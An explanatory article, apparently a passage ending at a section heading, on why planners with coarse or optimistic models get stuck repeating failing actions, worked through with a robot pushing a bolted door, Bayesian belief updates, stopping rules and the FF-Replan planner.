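# Why planners with optimistic models repeat failing actions

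## How planners use models, and what it means to try again

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out which actions will reach a goal before any of them are taken. It uses a model, which describes the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and the results those actions may have. An agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, then carries out the plan in the world.

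Models leave things out. This is usually harmless, and planning would often be impossible otherwise, but it can cause one specific kind of failure. The model assigns an action a fair chance of success, the action fails for a reason the model omits, and the planner picks it again because its model hasn't changed. An agent is in a retry loop when it keeps repeating a failing action, or a short cycle of actions, without getting closer to the goal.

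The example throughout is a robot that has to get into a room. It can push the door, which uses 1 unit of time or battery charge, or take a detour through another entrance, which uses 8 units and always works. The robot's model gives every push a 50% chance of opening the door, but it doesn't include the bolt on the far side. If the door is bolted, no push will ever open it, and the 50% is an illusory success probability, one that exists in the model but not in the robot's actual situation. The bolt is a hidden cause, a fact that determines whether the action works but that the model omits.

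### The door as a decision problem

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a goal, also known as a stochastic shortest path problem. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the cost C(s,a) of taking that action, a starting state and a set of goal states. A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. The robot's model has two states, *outside* and *inside*, and *inside* is the goal. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. "Push whenever outside" and "take the detour" are both policies.

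*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) states the Markov assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not change them. A robot that has just arrived at the door and one that has pushed it twenty times without success are both in the state *outside*, so the model gives both the same 50% chance of success on the next push.

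To choose between policies, the planner computes V(s), the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal from state s. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

$$V(s)=\min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

In words: take the cost of an action now, add the average cost of going on from wherever the action may lead, and pick the action for which the sum is smallest. Once inside, the robot has nothing left to pay, so V(*inside*) = 0. Outside, the equation reads

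$$V(\textit{outside})=\min\big[\,1+0.5\cdot 0+0.5\cdot V(\textit{outside}),\;\; 8\,\big]$$

V(*outside*) appears on both sides because a failed push leaves the robot where it started. If the robot pushes until the door opens, the expected cost x satisfies x = 1 + 0.5x, so x = 2. This is less than 8, so the planner chooses the push. Computers typically find this value by value iteration, which *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes as starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. With a first guess of 0, the estimates for the door are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

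If the door is bolted, the chance that a push leads inside is zero, and the equation for pushing becomes x = 1 + x, which has no finite solution. The true value of the pushing policy is therefore infinite, and the best the robot can do is 8. The planner still estimates the value of pushing as 2 because it has solved the Bellman equation correctly for the wrong T.

### Proper policies and dead ends

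A proper policy is one that reaches the goal with probability 1. In the robot's model, "push whenever outside" is proper because the chance of n failures in a row is 0.5 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows. If the door is bolted, the same policy is improper, while the detour is proper either way. Kolobov and colleagues use this distinction to define a stochastic shortest path problem. At least one policy must be proper from every state, and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from the states where it might not reach the goal. Under these conditions, minimising expected cost is enough to rule out improper policies, provided that the model correctly represents which policies are improper.

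A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with thin ice. The direct path across the ice takes 10 time steps, but half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50, so the average is 0.5·10 + 0.5·50 = 30 steps. A path around the ice takes 20 steps, so it is the better choice.

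A robot that keeps pushing on the bolted door stays stuck, even though the detour is open. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) has separate terms for a state that is a dead end under one particular policy and a state that is a dead end under every policy. The robot at the door is in the first kind of state, so a change of policy would get it out.

If dead ends are unavoidable, every policy has an infinite expected cost. One remedy, from Kolobov and colleagues, is to set a finite penalty D for failure and let the agent accept this penalty and give up as soon as the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. With D set at 100, the robot at the door would still never give up, because it would compute the expected cost from the same model and get 2 after every failed push.

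### What the agent cannot see

So far the robot has known which state it is in. Often an agent can't observe a fact that matters, a condition known as partial observability. It then needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world may be in and is revised after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent starts in one of the other three, with equal probability, and a move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent learns about its position from failing to reach the goal. Beliefs also let an agent calculate whether to gather information before acting. In another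 example from Chowdhury and colleagues, two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps and one of them, chosen at random, is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, whereas first taking 2 steps to check a switch that shows which door is locked brings the total to 12. Likewise, a robot could count each failed push as evidence that the door is bolted if its model included the state *outside, door bolted*, which the two-state model lacks.

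### The replanning cycle

Agents seldom carry out a long plan from start to finish without checking. They usually replan as they go. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) describes a replanning algorithm for a kitchen robot that looks for objects in drawers and behind boxes. The robot computes a plan from its current belief, executes the first action, receives an observation, updates the belief and plans again. This lets the robot recover from many errors. If its base rolls a few centimetres too far, for example, the next plan starts from there.

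Replanning does not help when a failed action leaves the state unchanged. A deterministic planner always produces the same plan from the same state, model and goal. After a failed push, the robot is still *outside*, and the costs and probabilities in its model are the same as before. The planner again calculates a cost of 2 for the push and 8 for the detour, so each new plan begins with a push, no matter how many times the push has failed.

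Some randomness can help. Kaelbling and colleagues note that agents with no memory, which map each observation to a fixed action, tend in practice to get trapped in loops, and that choosing at random among actions improves their chances. But a planner that chooses at random only between equally good plans would keep pushing, because its two options, at 2 and 8, are not equally good.

Replanning can also loop when no action fails. Garrett and colleagues describe a robot that plans to move its base, move its arm and pick up an object. It moves the base as intended, replans, and gets a new plan that again begins with moving the base, to a slightly different spot. Each plan is valid, but the robot may never pick anything up. Their remedy is to make successive plans shrink, for instance by requiring each to have fewer actions than the last. This guarantees that the robot reaches its goal if every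 action has some real chance of success and there are no dead ends. Pushing a bolted door has no chance of success, so the guarantee doesn't apply. No plan shorter than a single push gets the robot inside, and when the algorithm finds no plan under the constraint, it drops the constraint and plans again, which with the two-state model would mean another push.

### Why planners use coarse models

Adding the bolt to the model would help, but there are a great many other facts that could matter, and tracking more of them makes planning harder. A coarse model leaves out some of the world's states, outcomes or causes so that planning takes less computation. The saving can be enormous, because each yes-or-no fact the model tracks doubles the number of possible combinations, and thirty such facts give more than a billion. Partial observability makes planning harder still, since the planner must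 reason about beliefs over states. Garrett and colleagues call solving such problems exactly intractable, and their robot instead solves a simplified version at each step.

People also plan with simplified models. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) describes a hiker returning to a tent, who could in principle plan every footstep but does better with a rough map of a few regions, a bridge and the camp. Abel says a good abstraction should be easy to find, make planning or learning faster, and still allow near-optimal behaviour. The two-state door model makes planning fast, but whether it allows good behaviour depends on how often people bolt the door.

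Pineda and Zilberstein measured how simplified models affect planning time and plan quality on a simulated racetrack with 34,897 states, where a car sometimes slips and fails to accelerate. Their simplest model, a determinization, keeps only the most likely result of each action. It cut planning time by a factor of several thousand, and the resulting drives, with replanning whenever something unexpected happened, were 19 to 35 percent worse than the optimum. A model that also allowed for one unlikely result at a time came within 4 percent of the optimum, and planning with it was still more than fifty times faster than with the full model. But each slip on the track is independent, so a car that has just slipped is no more likely to slip on the next move. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how coarse models perform when the cause of a failure persists, as a bolt does.

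A model can also be wrong without anyone having chosen to simplify it. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot arm that has to carry an object over an obstacle. The model treats the object as light, but it is heavy, so the joints reach their torque limits and the arm sticks below the height that the plan requires. Correcting the model would require working out that the mass was the problem and then estimating it. Some models also come from long computations done beforehand, which nobody can redo while the robot waits.

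### The three ingredients of a retry loop

A retry loop like the one at the door starts and continues only while three conditions hold: the model overrates an action, the action's failure leaves the planner's state unchanged, and the planner doesn't update its model after the failure.

The model's overrating of the door matters only if it is large enough to change which action the robot chooses. If the detour cost 1.5 instead of 8, the robot would take it at once, and nobody would discover that the model was wrong about the door.

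Failed actions often leave the state unchanged, because many actions do nothing when their conditions are not met. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this a rule of their formal model for robots that maintain a Moon base, in which a reversible action whose precondition is false aborts and leaves the world as it was. In their leading example, a robot resets a tripped circuit breaker, which trips again within seconds because a power module inside has failed. The unit is then back in the state that called for a reset. Failure on the thin ice does far more harm, but it leaves the agent in a new state, with no second crossing to attempt. "Unchanged" needs a loose reading, though, because the position of Garrett and colleagues' wandering base differed every time, but never in a way that shortened the remaining plan.

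The crudest way to update after a failed action is to count attempts. In Huang and colleagues' example, the conventional flight procedure resets the breaker three times, then stops and waits for instructions from Earth. This ends the loop without explaining or repairing the fault. Huang and colleagues' own system records the assumptions under which an attempt failed.

Vemula and colleagues show that a planner can work around a failed action without correcting its model's predictions. When an action turns out differently from the prediction, their method, CMAX, raises the cost of that action in that state to the number of states, while ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1. The same planner then looks for another way. The arm with the heavy object went behind the obstacle instead of over it. At the door, one failed push would raise the cost of pushing above that of the detour, so the robot would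 walk around. In small state spaces, CMAX provably reaches the goal as long as there is always a route that avoids every action already marked as faulty.

How widely a planner applies each correction also matters. In simulation, Vemula and colleagues disabled one joint of a seven-jointed arm and ran ten trials. CMAX, which extends each penalty to similar arm positions, succeeded in all ten, while a planner that corrected its model one position at a time succeeded in three. The disabled joint fails in every position, so a planner that corrects its model for only one can still try the joint again from the next.

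An agent can also repeat itself despite having all the mechanisms it needs to update. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) ran three current planners on simulated household tasks, 450 episodes each, and counted the episodes in which a planner issued an identical action or sequence several times in a row. This happened in 41.1 percent of episodes for Tru-POMDP, which maintains an explicit belief; 30.2 percent for VLM-TAMP, which replans with a symbolic planner when execution runs into difficulty; and 2.4 percent for ReAct, in which a model picks one action at a time with its action history in view. The counts do not show why. One possible reason is that Tru-POMDP's belief covers the task's goals and possible object locations, while its search treats the effect of each action as certain. A failure whose cause lies outside that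 belief would then leave it unchanged. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that revising the action sequence may not be enough when the planning model does not describe the robot's situation.

Repeating an action that has just failed is sometimes reasonable. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) describes an acting system that, when it retries a task, excludes every method that has already failed. The paper acknowledges that this can be too strict, since a method that failed once may succeed later, and a difficult grasp may take several attempts. In a delivery task, the system's programmers therefore had each failed action report whether a retry made sense, and an unmet precondition counted as a reason to stop.

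## When another attempt is worth making

Whether to retry a failed action depends on whether the cause of the failure will still be there. Suppose a door sticks, and a push frees it only if the robot's arm meets it at the right angle. If the angle varies at random from push to push, the failures are independent, and the next push is as likely to work as the last one was. A bolt causes persistent failure because it stays in place and blocks every later push. The same task often involves both kinds of failure, since a door that isn't bolted can still stick.

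With independent failures, the cost of retrying until success is easy to work out. Let each push cost c and open the door with chance p. The robot always makes the first push, makes the second only if the first fails, which has chance 1 − p, and makes the third with chance (1 − p)². The expected cost is therefore

$$c\,\big[1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{c}{p}$$

With c = 1 and p = 0.5 this gives the robot's earlier estimate of 2.

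The formula requires the chance of success to be at least p after every possible history of earlier trials, not just on the first attempt. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026), a paper on fair division whose method repeats a random trial until it works, states this condition exactly. Independent failures meet it, but persistent ones don't, because a run of failures makes it more likely that the agent faces a case in which the action can't work.

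The illusory part of a success probability is the chance the model assigns to the next attempt minus the attempt's actual chance given the hidden cause. The model's estimate can still be correct on average. If 200 of 1,000 doors open at the first push, 0.2 is the right probability for a door picked at random, but for a robot at a bolted door the whole 0.2 is illusory, because pushing cannot open it.

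Martin and Allen (1991), in *A Language for Planning with Statistics*, describe how such figures arise. In their example, a robot engineer couples railway cars by backing up until it hits one. This never works from the wrong track. If the planner's description of the action includes the track, being on the right one is a precondition. Otherwise, failures on the wrong track only lower the action's overall success rate.

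### What averaging does to the estimate

Suppose that a hidden cause gives each door its own p, which stays the same from push to push. A model that averages over the cause gives every push the chance E[p], the mean over all doors, and predicts a cost of c/E[p]. But the robot doesn't get a new door after each failure. At a door with chance p it pays c/p on average, so its true expected cost over all doors is c·E[1/p]. This is never smaller than the prediction:

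$$c\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{p}\right]\;\ge\;\frac{c}{E[p]}$$

The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average. A direct proof takes two lines. Write m for E[p]. A square is never negative, so

$$\frac{1}{p}\Big(1-\frac{p}{m}\Big)^2\ge 0,\qquad\text{which expands to}\qquad \frac{1}{p}\ge\frac{2}{m}-\frac{p}{m^2}$$

Averaging both sides over the doors turns the right-hand side into 2/m − 1/m = 1/m. The two costs are equal only if every door has the same p.

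The averaging model can greatly underestimate the number of pushes needed even when every door eventually opens. If half the doors open with probability 0.9 on each push and half with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the model predicts 2 pushes per door. The true expected number is the average of 1.11 and 10, or about 5.6, because the robot makes most of its pushes at the difficult doors. If any share of the doors has p = 0, the expected number is infinite. It is also infinite when p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because doors with p close to zero are common enough to make E[1/p] infinite, but the averaging model still predicts 2.

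The averaging model's figure would be correct for a robot that walked to a new, randomly chosen door after every failure. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies for language models attempting problems with checkable answers. One stays on each problem until the model solves it, which takes an average of E[1/p] attempts per problem. The other moves on after each failed attempt and returns later, which takes 1/E[p] when the pool of problems is large. The researchers prove that the second is the best policy of its kind, whatever the mix of difficulties. In recorded attempts by a coding agent at real software issues, it solved the same number of problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. A robot that needs to get into one particular room can't switch doors, so the larger figure, E[1/p], applies to it.

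Using an average success chance also makes long runs of failure look rarer than they are. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by language models at 128 mathematics problems. If each attempt at a problem has success chance p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) to the power k, which shrinks exponentially. The average of this chance across problems shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because a few problems with tiny success chances remain unsolved. For doors with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 11. A model that uses the average p of 0.5 for every push gives 1 in 1,024.

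### The door, with and without a belief

Suppose that half of all doors are bolted and that an unbolted door opens with chance 0.4 per push. A push still costs 1 and the detour 8. The averaging model gives each push a 0.5·0.4 + 0.5·0 = 0.2 chance of opening the door, so it predicts that pushing until the door opens will cost 1/0.2 = 5. The robot pushes because this is less than the detour's cost of 8. A failed push doesn't change these estimates, so the robot keeps pushing a bolted door forever.

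A Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities in the light of what it observes, includes the bolt among the possible states. Let b be its probability that the door is unbolted. After a failed push, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{\text{new}}=\frac{0.6\,b}{1-0.4\,b}$$

Let b be the chance that the door is unbolted. After a failed push, the new b is the chance that the door is unbolted and the push fails, divided by the total chance that the push fails. If b starts at 0.5, it drops to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 after one failure and 0.225/0.85 ≈ 0.265 after a second. The chance that the next push succeeds is 0.4b.

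| Failed pushes so far | Chance the door is unbolted | Chance the next push opens it | That chance × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.106 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.071 | 0.57 |

A push costs 1 and, if it works, saves the robot a detour costing 8. With q for the chance that it works, one more push pays for itself when 8q > 1. This holds for the first two pushes and not for the third, so the agent pushes at most twice and then takes the detour. It always pays for the first push. With chance 0.8 it also pays for a second, and with chance 0.85 that one fails too and the detour follows:

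$$1+0.8\,\big(1+0.85\cdot 8\big)=7.24$$

Going straight to the detour costs 8. Allowing only one push costs 7.40, allowing three costs 7.34, and allowing ten costs 10.27. The averaging model predicts 5, which is lower than any cost the robot can achieve.

The rule 8q > 1 looks only one push ahead, and it isn't obvious that this is enough. A third push might not pay for itself alone but might be worthwhile as the first of several. To check, compare a plan that allows n + 1 pushes with one that allows n. They differ only if the first n all fail. Call the chance of that S and let q be the chance that the next push works. The longer plan changes the expected cost by

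$$S\,(1-8q)$$

Every failure lowers q, so once 8q falls below 1 it stays there, and each further push adds to the expected cost. The expected cost is therefore lowest when the plan allows two pushes.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a repeated activity, gives the general version of this argument. It calls a problem monotone if, once the one-step rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. The one-step rule is optimal in a monotone problem with a limited number of steps. With no limit, it is still optimal if the outcome splits into a bounded part and a penalty that never decreases, as it does at the door. Proofreading has the same form. If a text has 20 misprints on average, each reading catches half of those left, and a missed misprint is as bad as another reading, the rule is to stop after four readings.

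Looking one step ahead can give the wrong answer when a failed attempt makes a different one more promising. In Ross (1968), *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, a searcher looks for an object in several boxes and may give up at any time. In one example, each search costs 50 and finding the object earns 100. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4, where a search always finds it, and in the second with probability 0.6, where a search finds it 65 percent of the time. Any single search loses money on average, and so does the best plan that allows two. But searching the first box once and then the second up to twice gains 2.15 on average, because an empty first box proves that the object is in the second. The robot's case is different because it has only one door to push, and a failed push never improves its chances there.

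*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a location that nobody can search, which corresponds to the bolt, and a penalty for giving up, which corresponds to the detour. With m searchable locations, and under a condition on the penalty, looking m steps ahead is enough to decide when to stop. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) has a case closer to the door, with a single unknown chance of success, where the aim is to stop on the last success in a series. The one-step rule still stops too early in this case, and later results can make continuing attractive again.

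An agent that stops trying can miss an action that would eventually have worked. The Bayesian agent gives up on 36 percent of unbolted doors, since two pushes both fail with probability 0.6·0.6, and after that it learns nothing more about them. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) finds the same effect when many agents decide in turn whether to pay for an investigation. Repeated failures lower the shared belief until nobody investigates, and the belief then stops changing. The number of attempts is finite whichever hidden state is true.

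An agent can follow the door's stopping rule without computing beliefs as it goes, because the belief depends only on how many pushes have failed. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* suggests a chain of extra states for an action that has failed once, twice and so on, where the robot may retry or stop in each state. If each state has its own success chance, here 0.20, 0.15 and 0.106, an ordinary planner will find the two-push rule. If they all had a success chance of 0.2, the robot would push endlessly again.

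### Other reasons to repeat an action

The Bayesian agent gives its first push at a bolted door a 0.20 chance of success, but the true chance is again zero, so this estimate is also illusory by the definition above. The agent cannot yet know about the bolt, and any forecast made under uncertainty can be wrong in a particular case. Its first two pushes are justified persistence because each is worth making given everything the agent has observed, including any failures so far. In a retry loop, failures don't change the estimate that leads to the next attempt.

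An observer therefore can't tell the two apart by counting repetitions. With a detour cost of 100, the same Bayesian agent would keep pushing as long as the chance of success exceeded 1 in 100, so it would leave after eight failures. Its first eight pushes would look the same as the averaging robot's. The observer could distinguish them by varying the detour's cost or by looking at the agent's estimate after each failure.

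A learning agent may also repeat a failing action because it sometimes ignores its estimates and chooses at random, to find out about actions it would otherwise neglect. The same randomness also gets it away from the door. If the averaging robot chose at random on one step in ten, and picked the detour half of those times, it would have a 0.05 chance of leaving at each step. It would push a bolted door 19 times on average before leaving, which is far too many but not endless.

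Optimism doesn't cause a loop if the planner updates its model after each failure. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, a traveller crosses a road network and learns that a road is blocked only by trying to use it. *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026) explains that many strategies delete each road found to be blocked and compute a new shortest path from the traveller's current position. A traveller who follows such a strategy can start by assuming that every road is open and still run into each blockage at most once. The trip can still be long, because with up to k blocked roads, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a trip shorter than 2k + 1 times the best route in hindsight.

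Martin and Allen's railway robot revises its optimism more gradually. Its old coupling program has worked 500 times in 1,000, and its programmer recommends a new one. The robot uses the new program until the range of plausible success rates for that program lies wholly below the range for the old one. It switches back after one success in nine tries, but not after one in eight.

### Causes that change and chances that are small

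Some causes of failure go away with time. The bolt might be on a timer. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) considers an option that will start to produce rewards at an unknown time, or never. Each unsuccessful step rules out one possible time and raises the probabilities of the remaining times and of "never". Suppose that the timer releases the bolt at one of the next five pushes, with probability 0.12 each, and that with probability 0.4 it never does. The chance that the next push works then rises with every failure, from 0.12 to 0.14, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.23, and drops to zero after the fifth. Under the one-step rule, the robot would leave at once, because 8·0.12 is less than 1. But pushing up to five times and then leaving costs 7.0 on average, against 8 for the detour. The robot is therefore justified in pushing up to five times, but a sixth push would be a mistake.

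A planner that permanently rules out an action after one failure would do badly at this door. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (2017) describes a variant in which blocked roads reopen after a recovery time, so the traveller can wait or go another way. The original problem is the special case in which blocked roads never reopen. A model therefore needs to include how long the cause of a failure is likely to last, and "independent" and "persistent" are the two ends of that range.

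Other causes get worse with each attempt. If a latch jams a little more with every push, the chance of success might halve each time, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 and so on. Every push could still work, but the chance that the robot never succeeds, however many times it pushes, is about 39 percent. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* uses the fact that, for independent attempts that each have a chance of success below 1, endless failure has a positive probability exactly when those chances add up to a finite number. Here they add up to 0.8. A model that kept the chance at 0.4 would be right about the first push but would overestimate each later one by a growing amount. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* treats the general case, in which both the cost and the chance of success depend on how often the searcher has already looked in the same place,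 and works out when the expected cost can be finite.

The most awkward case is an action with a small but real chance of success. If a stiff door opens once in 1,000 pushes, a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get in. This satisfies the fairness assumption that endless attempts produce every possible outcome, but the robot will need 1,000 pushes on average to avoid a detour costing 8. A model that gives each push a 0.5 chance of success is nearly as misleading here as it is at a bolted door, which is why the definition compares the model's probability with the true one and doesn't require the true one to be zero.

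An agent also can't tell a small chance from none by trying a few times. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of whether language models can produce a word they seem to know, takes 20 random samples per word. An answer that appears in 10 percent of samples would be missing from all 20 about 12 percent of the time. Even when all 20 fail, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. But the robot only needs to know whether the chance is above 1 in 8, not whether it is zero. Using the count alone, it would need 23 failures in a row to rule that out with 95 percent confidence. The Bayesian agent leaves after two because it already knows how common bolts are.

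### When the cause is missing from the model

Planning with full probabilities means keeping a belief over hidden causes and updating it after every failure. This works at the door with the known bolt, but a belief can only shift towards causes that the model contains. Suppose the robot's model allows for loose doors, which open with chance 0.8 on each push, and stiff doors, which open with chance 0.2, but not for bolted ones. If the door is bolted, the robot updates correctly after each failure and becomes more and more certain that the door is stiff. Its estimate of the chance that the next push will work falls towards 0.2 but never below it. Since 8·0.2 is 1.6, another push always looks worthwhile, so the robot pushes forever.

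Learning the wrong quantity has a similar effect. Suppose a robot has pushed 1,000 different doors once each and opened 200. If it adds each new failure at a bolted door to this record, it is estimating how often doors open in general, when it needs to know about this one. The first failure would lower its estimate only from 200/1,000 to 200/1,001, and the robot would fail 600 times before it rated pushing no better than the detour.

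The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much the list of causes can matter. For 31 days, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later used this and other failed searches to work out where the wreck was likely to be. As in the door example, they multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results.

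That chance depends on which explanations for the silence the model includes. Stone and colleagues put the probability of detecting a working beacon within range at 0.9, and capped it there because earlier estimates by manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic. If both beacons were certain to work and were detected independently, the ships would miss a wreck within range only 1 percent of the time. But a beacon survives a crash only about 80 percent of the time. Allowing for this raises the chance of a miss to 8 percent if the beacons survive or fail independently, and to 28 percent if they survive or fail together. The analysts gave the 28 percent figure three times the weight of the 8 percent figure and used the weighted average, 23 percent.

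In April 2011, after a week of renewed searching, the wreck was found in an area that the ships had already covered thoroughly. Tests on a recovered beacon showed that it gave no signal even with a full battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons and drawn a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas. They concluded that it would have been better to include beacon failure and the wreck's location in a single calculation. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) adds that searchers who had treated the area as already ruled out would never have found the wreck. This error is the reverse of the robot's, since it makes people abandon a place where another attempt would succeed, but both errors arise when an attempt seemed likely to work and, for a hidden reason, could not.

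Nobody can list every cause in advance. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris. Stone and colleagues found this implausible under their assumptions, so in one part of their analysis they gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us".

The same device would make the robot leave the door. In the original model, every push has a 50 percent chance of success. If we set aside a 5 percent probability that no push will ever work, for whatever reason, the chance that the next push succeeds falls below 1 in 8 after six failures, and the robot leaves. If we set aside only 1 in 1,000, it leaves after twelve. Even a very small probability is enough because a long run of failures is so unlikely under the original model that an unknown cause soon becomes the better explanation.

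*Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (Ha and Haddawy, 1996) offers a different safeguard for models that must stay coarse. It gives each simplified action a range of probabilities instead of a single average. The door's chance of opening on each push would range from 0 to 0.4, so the expected cost of pushing until it opened would range from 2.5 to infinity, showing that the estimate was unreliable. The planner would still need a rule for choosing between actions. If it compared worst cases, it would take the detour immediately, at a cost of 8 instead of 7.24. This method, too, depends on someone having thought to include bolted doors in the range.

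A planner can avoid that requirement by reserving some probability for unknown causes, but this doesn't specify which other actions such a cause would affect. If the robot can't open the door because its drive motor is failing, the detour won't work either.

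## Planning as if failure could not happen

Determinization makes planning take less computation by leaving chance out of the model. It replaces an action with several possible outcomes with one or more actions that each have a single certain outcome. The planner then only has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, which programs called classical planners do very quickly. If an action turns out differently from the plan, the agent replans.

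To isolate the effect of this simplification, suppose the robot's door is stiff instead of bolted. Each push opens it with probability 0.1, regardless of earlier pushes, and the robot's full model includes this probability. A push still costs 1 and the detour 8. Pushing until the door opens costs 1/0.1 = 10 on average, so the robot should take the detour. If it pushes anyway, the error comes from the determinization, because the full model is correct.

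### Two ways to remove chance

Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. At the stiff door that outcome is failure, so the planner assumes the push has no effect and takes the detour. This is the right choice, but the planner would make it even if the detour cost 100, and it would find no plan if there were no detour. If the door opened with probability 0.6, the planner would assume the push always works.

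All-outcomes determinization turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that is certain to succeed. Pushing the door becomes two actions, "push, and the door opens" and "push, and the door stays shut", each with a cost of 1. Only the first is useful, so the planner estimates that getting inside will cost 1. When the robot pushes, the door stays shut nine times in ten. The estimate is still 1 after each failure, so the robot keeps pushing until the door opens, at an average cost of 10. The determinized model treats the chance that a push opens the door as 1 when it is really 0.1, an overestimate of 0.9.

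### How FF-Replan works

The best-known planner of this kind is the one that Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe. It uses an existing classical planner called FF. FF-Replan determinizes the problem once, before the agent starts to act, and then repeats three steps:

1. Look up the current state in a table of states and actions, which is empty at first.
2. If the state is missing, call FF to find a plan from there. Work out which states the plan would pass through if every action had its determinized outcome, and store each of them with its action.
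3. Execute the action stored for the current state and observe the new state.

Suppose a robot arm is stacking blocks and drops one on the table. The stored actions don't cover this state, so FF makes a new plan that begins by picking up the block. Replanning handles this sort of failure well.

At the stiff door, with all-outcomes determinization, the program stores "push" from the first plan in its table as the action for the state *outside*. After a failed push the robot is still *outside*, so the program uses the stored action and pushes again without calling FF. If the door were bolted, the robot would push forever and the program would never compute a second plan. Yoon and colleagues suggest repairing the table during execution, for example to break out of loops, as a future improvement.

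The all-outcomes version does guarantee that every action it chooses begins some sequence with a non-zero probability of reaching the goal, so it stops acting once it is in a dead end. But that probability can be tiny, and the planner has no information about its size.

### Success in the planning competitions

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. A server simulated each problem, and planners had fifteen minutes to attempt it thirty times. Most of the other entrants used methods designed for MDPs. The winning version of FF-Replan used most-likely-outcome determinization. Yoon and colleagues reported that it reached the goal in all thirty trials on 13 of the 20 problems.

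Twelve of those 13 problems came from two domains, Blocksworld and Boxworld. In Blocksworld a block may fall on the table, and in Boxworld, a delivery problem, a vehicle occasionally drives to the wrong city. In both, the intended outcome of each action is the most likely one, and a failure leaves the agent close to where it should be. Yoon and colleagues call these conditions ideal for replanning.

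They later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, and it succeeded in every trial on 16 of them. The two versions differed most on a travel problem called ztravel, in which each journey needs a separate "complete" action that usually does nothing, so the agent has to repeat it until it works. The most-likely-outcome version never reached the goal, because its model contained only the outcome in which nothing happens. The all-outcomes version reached it all thirty times. The optimism that would trap a robot at a bolted door solved this problem, while a planner that ruled out every failed action would have been stuck.

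This kind of persistence can take a long time. In a similar domain at the 2006 competition, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in every trial and took 246 actions on average. The official winner, FPG, succeeded in 27 percent of trials and took 45 actions in its successful ones, although it may have solved only the easier problems. FF-Replan wasn't an official entrant that year, but it had a higher success rate than FPG in eight of the nine domains.

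Both versions of FF-Replan did badly on problems where a mistake could be final. One problem in 2004 offered a route with spare tyres at some locations and a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare nearby ended the trial. Each version reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while the best entrant reached it in all 30. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most competition problems had not tested the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. FF-Replan succeeded in 82 percent of the tyre trials in 2006, but they found that many of those problems needed no careful choice of route, and that the planner appeared to have been lucky on the others.

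### Problems where replanning comes too late

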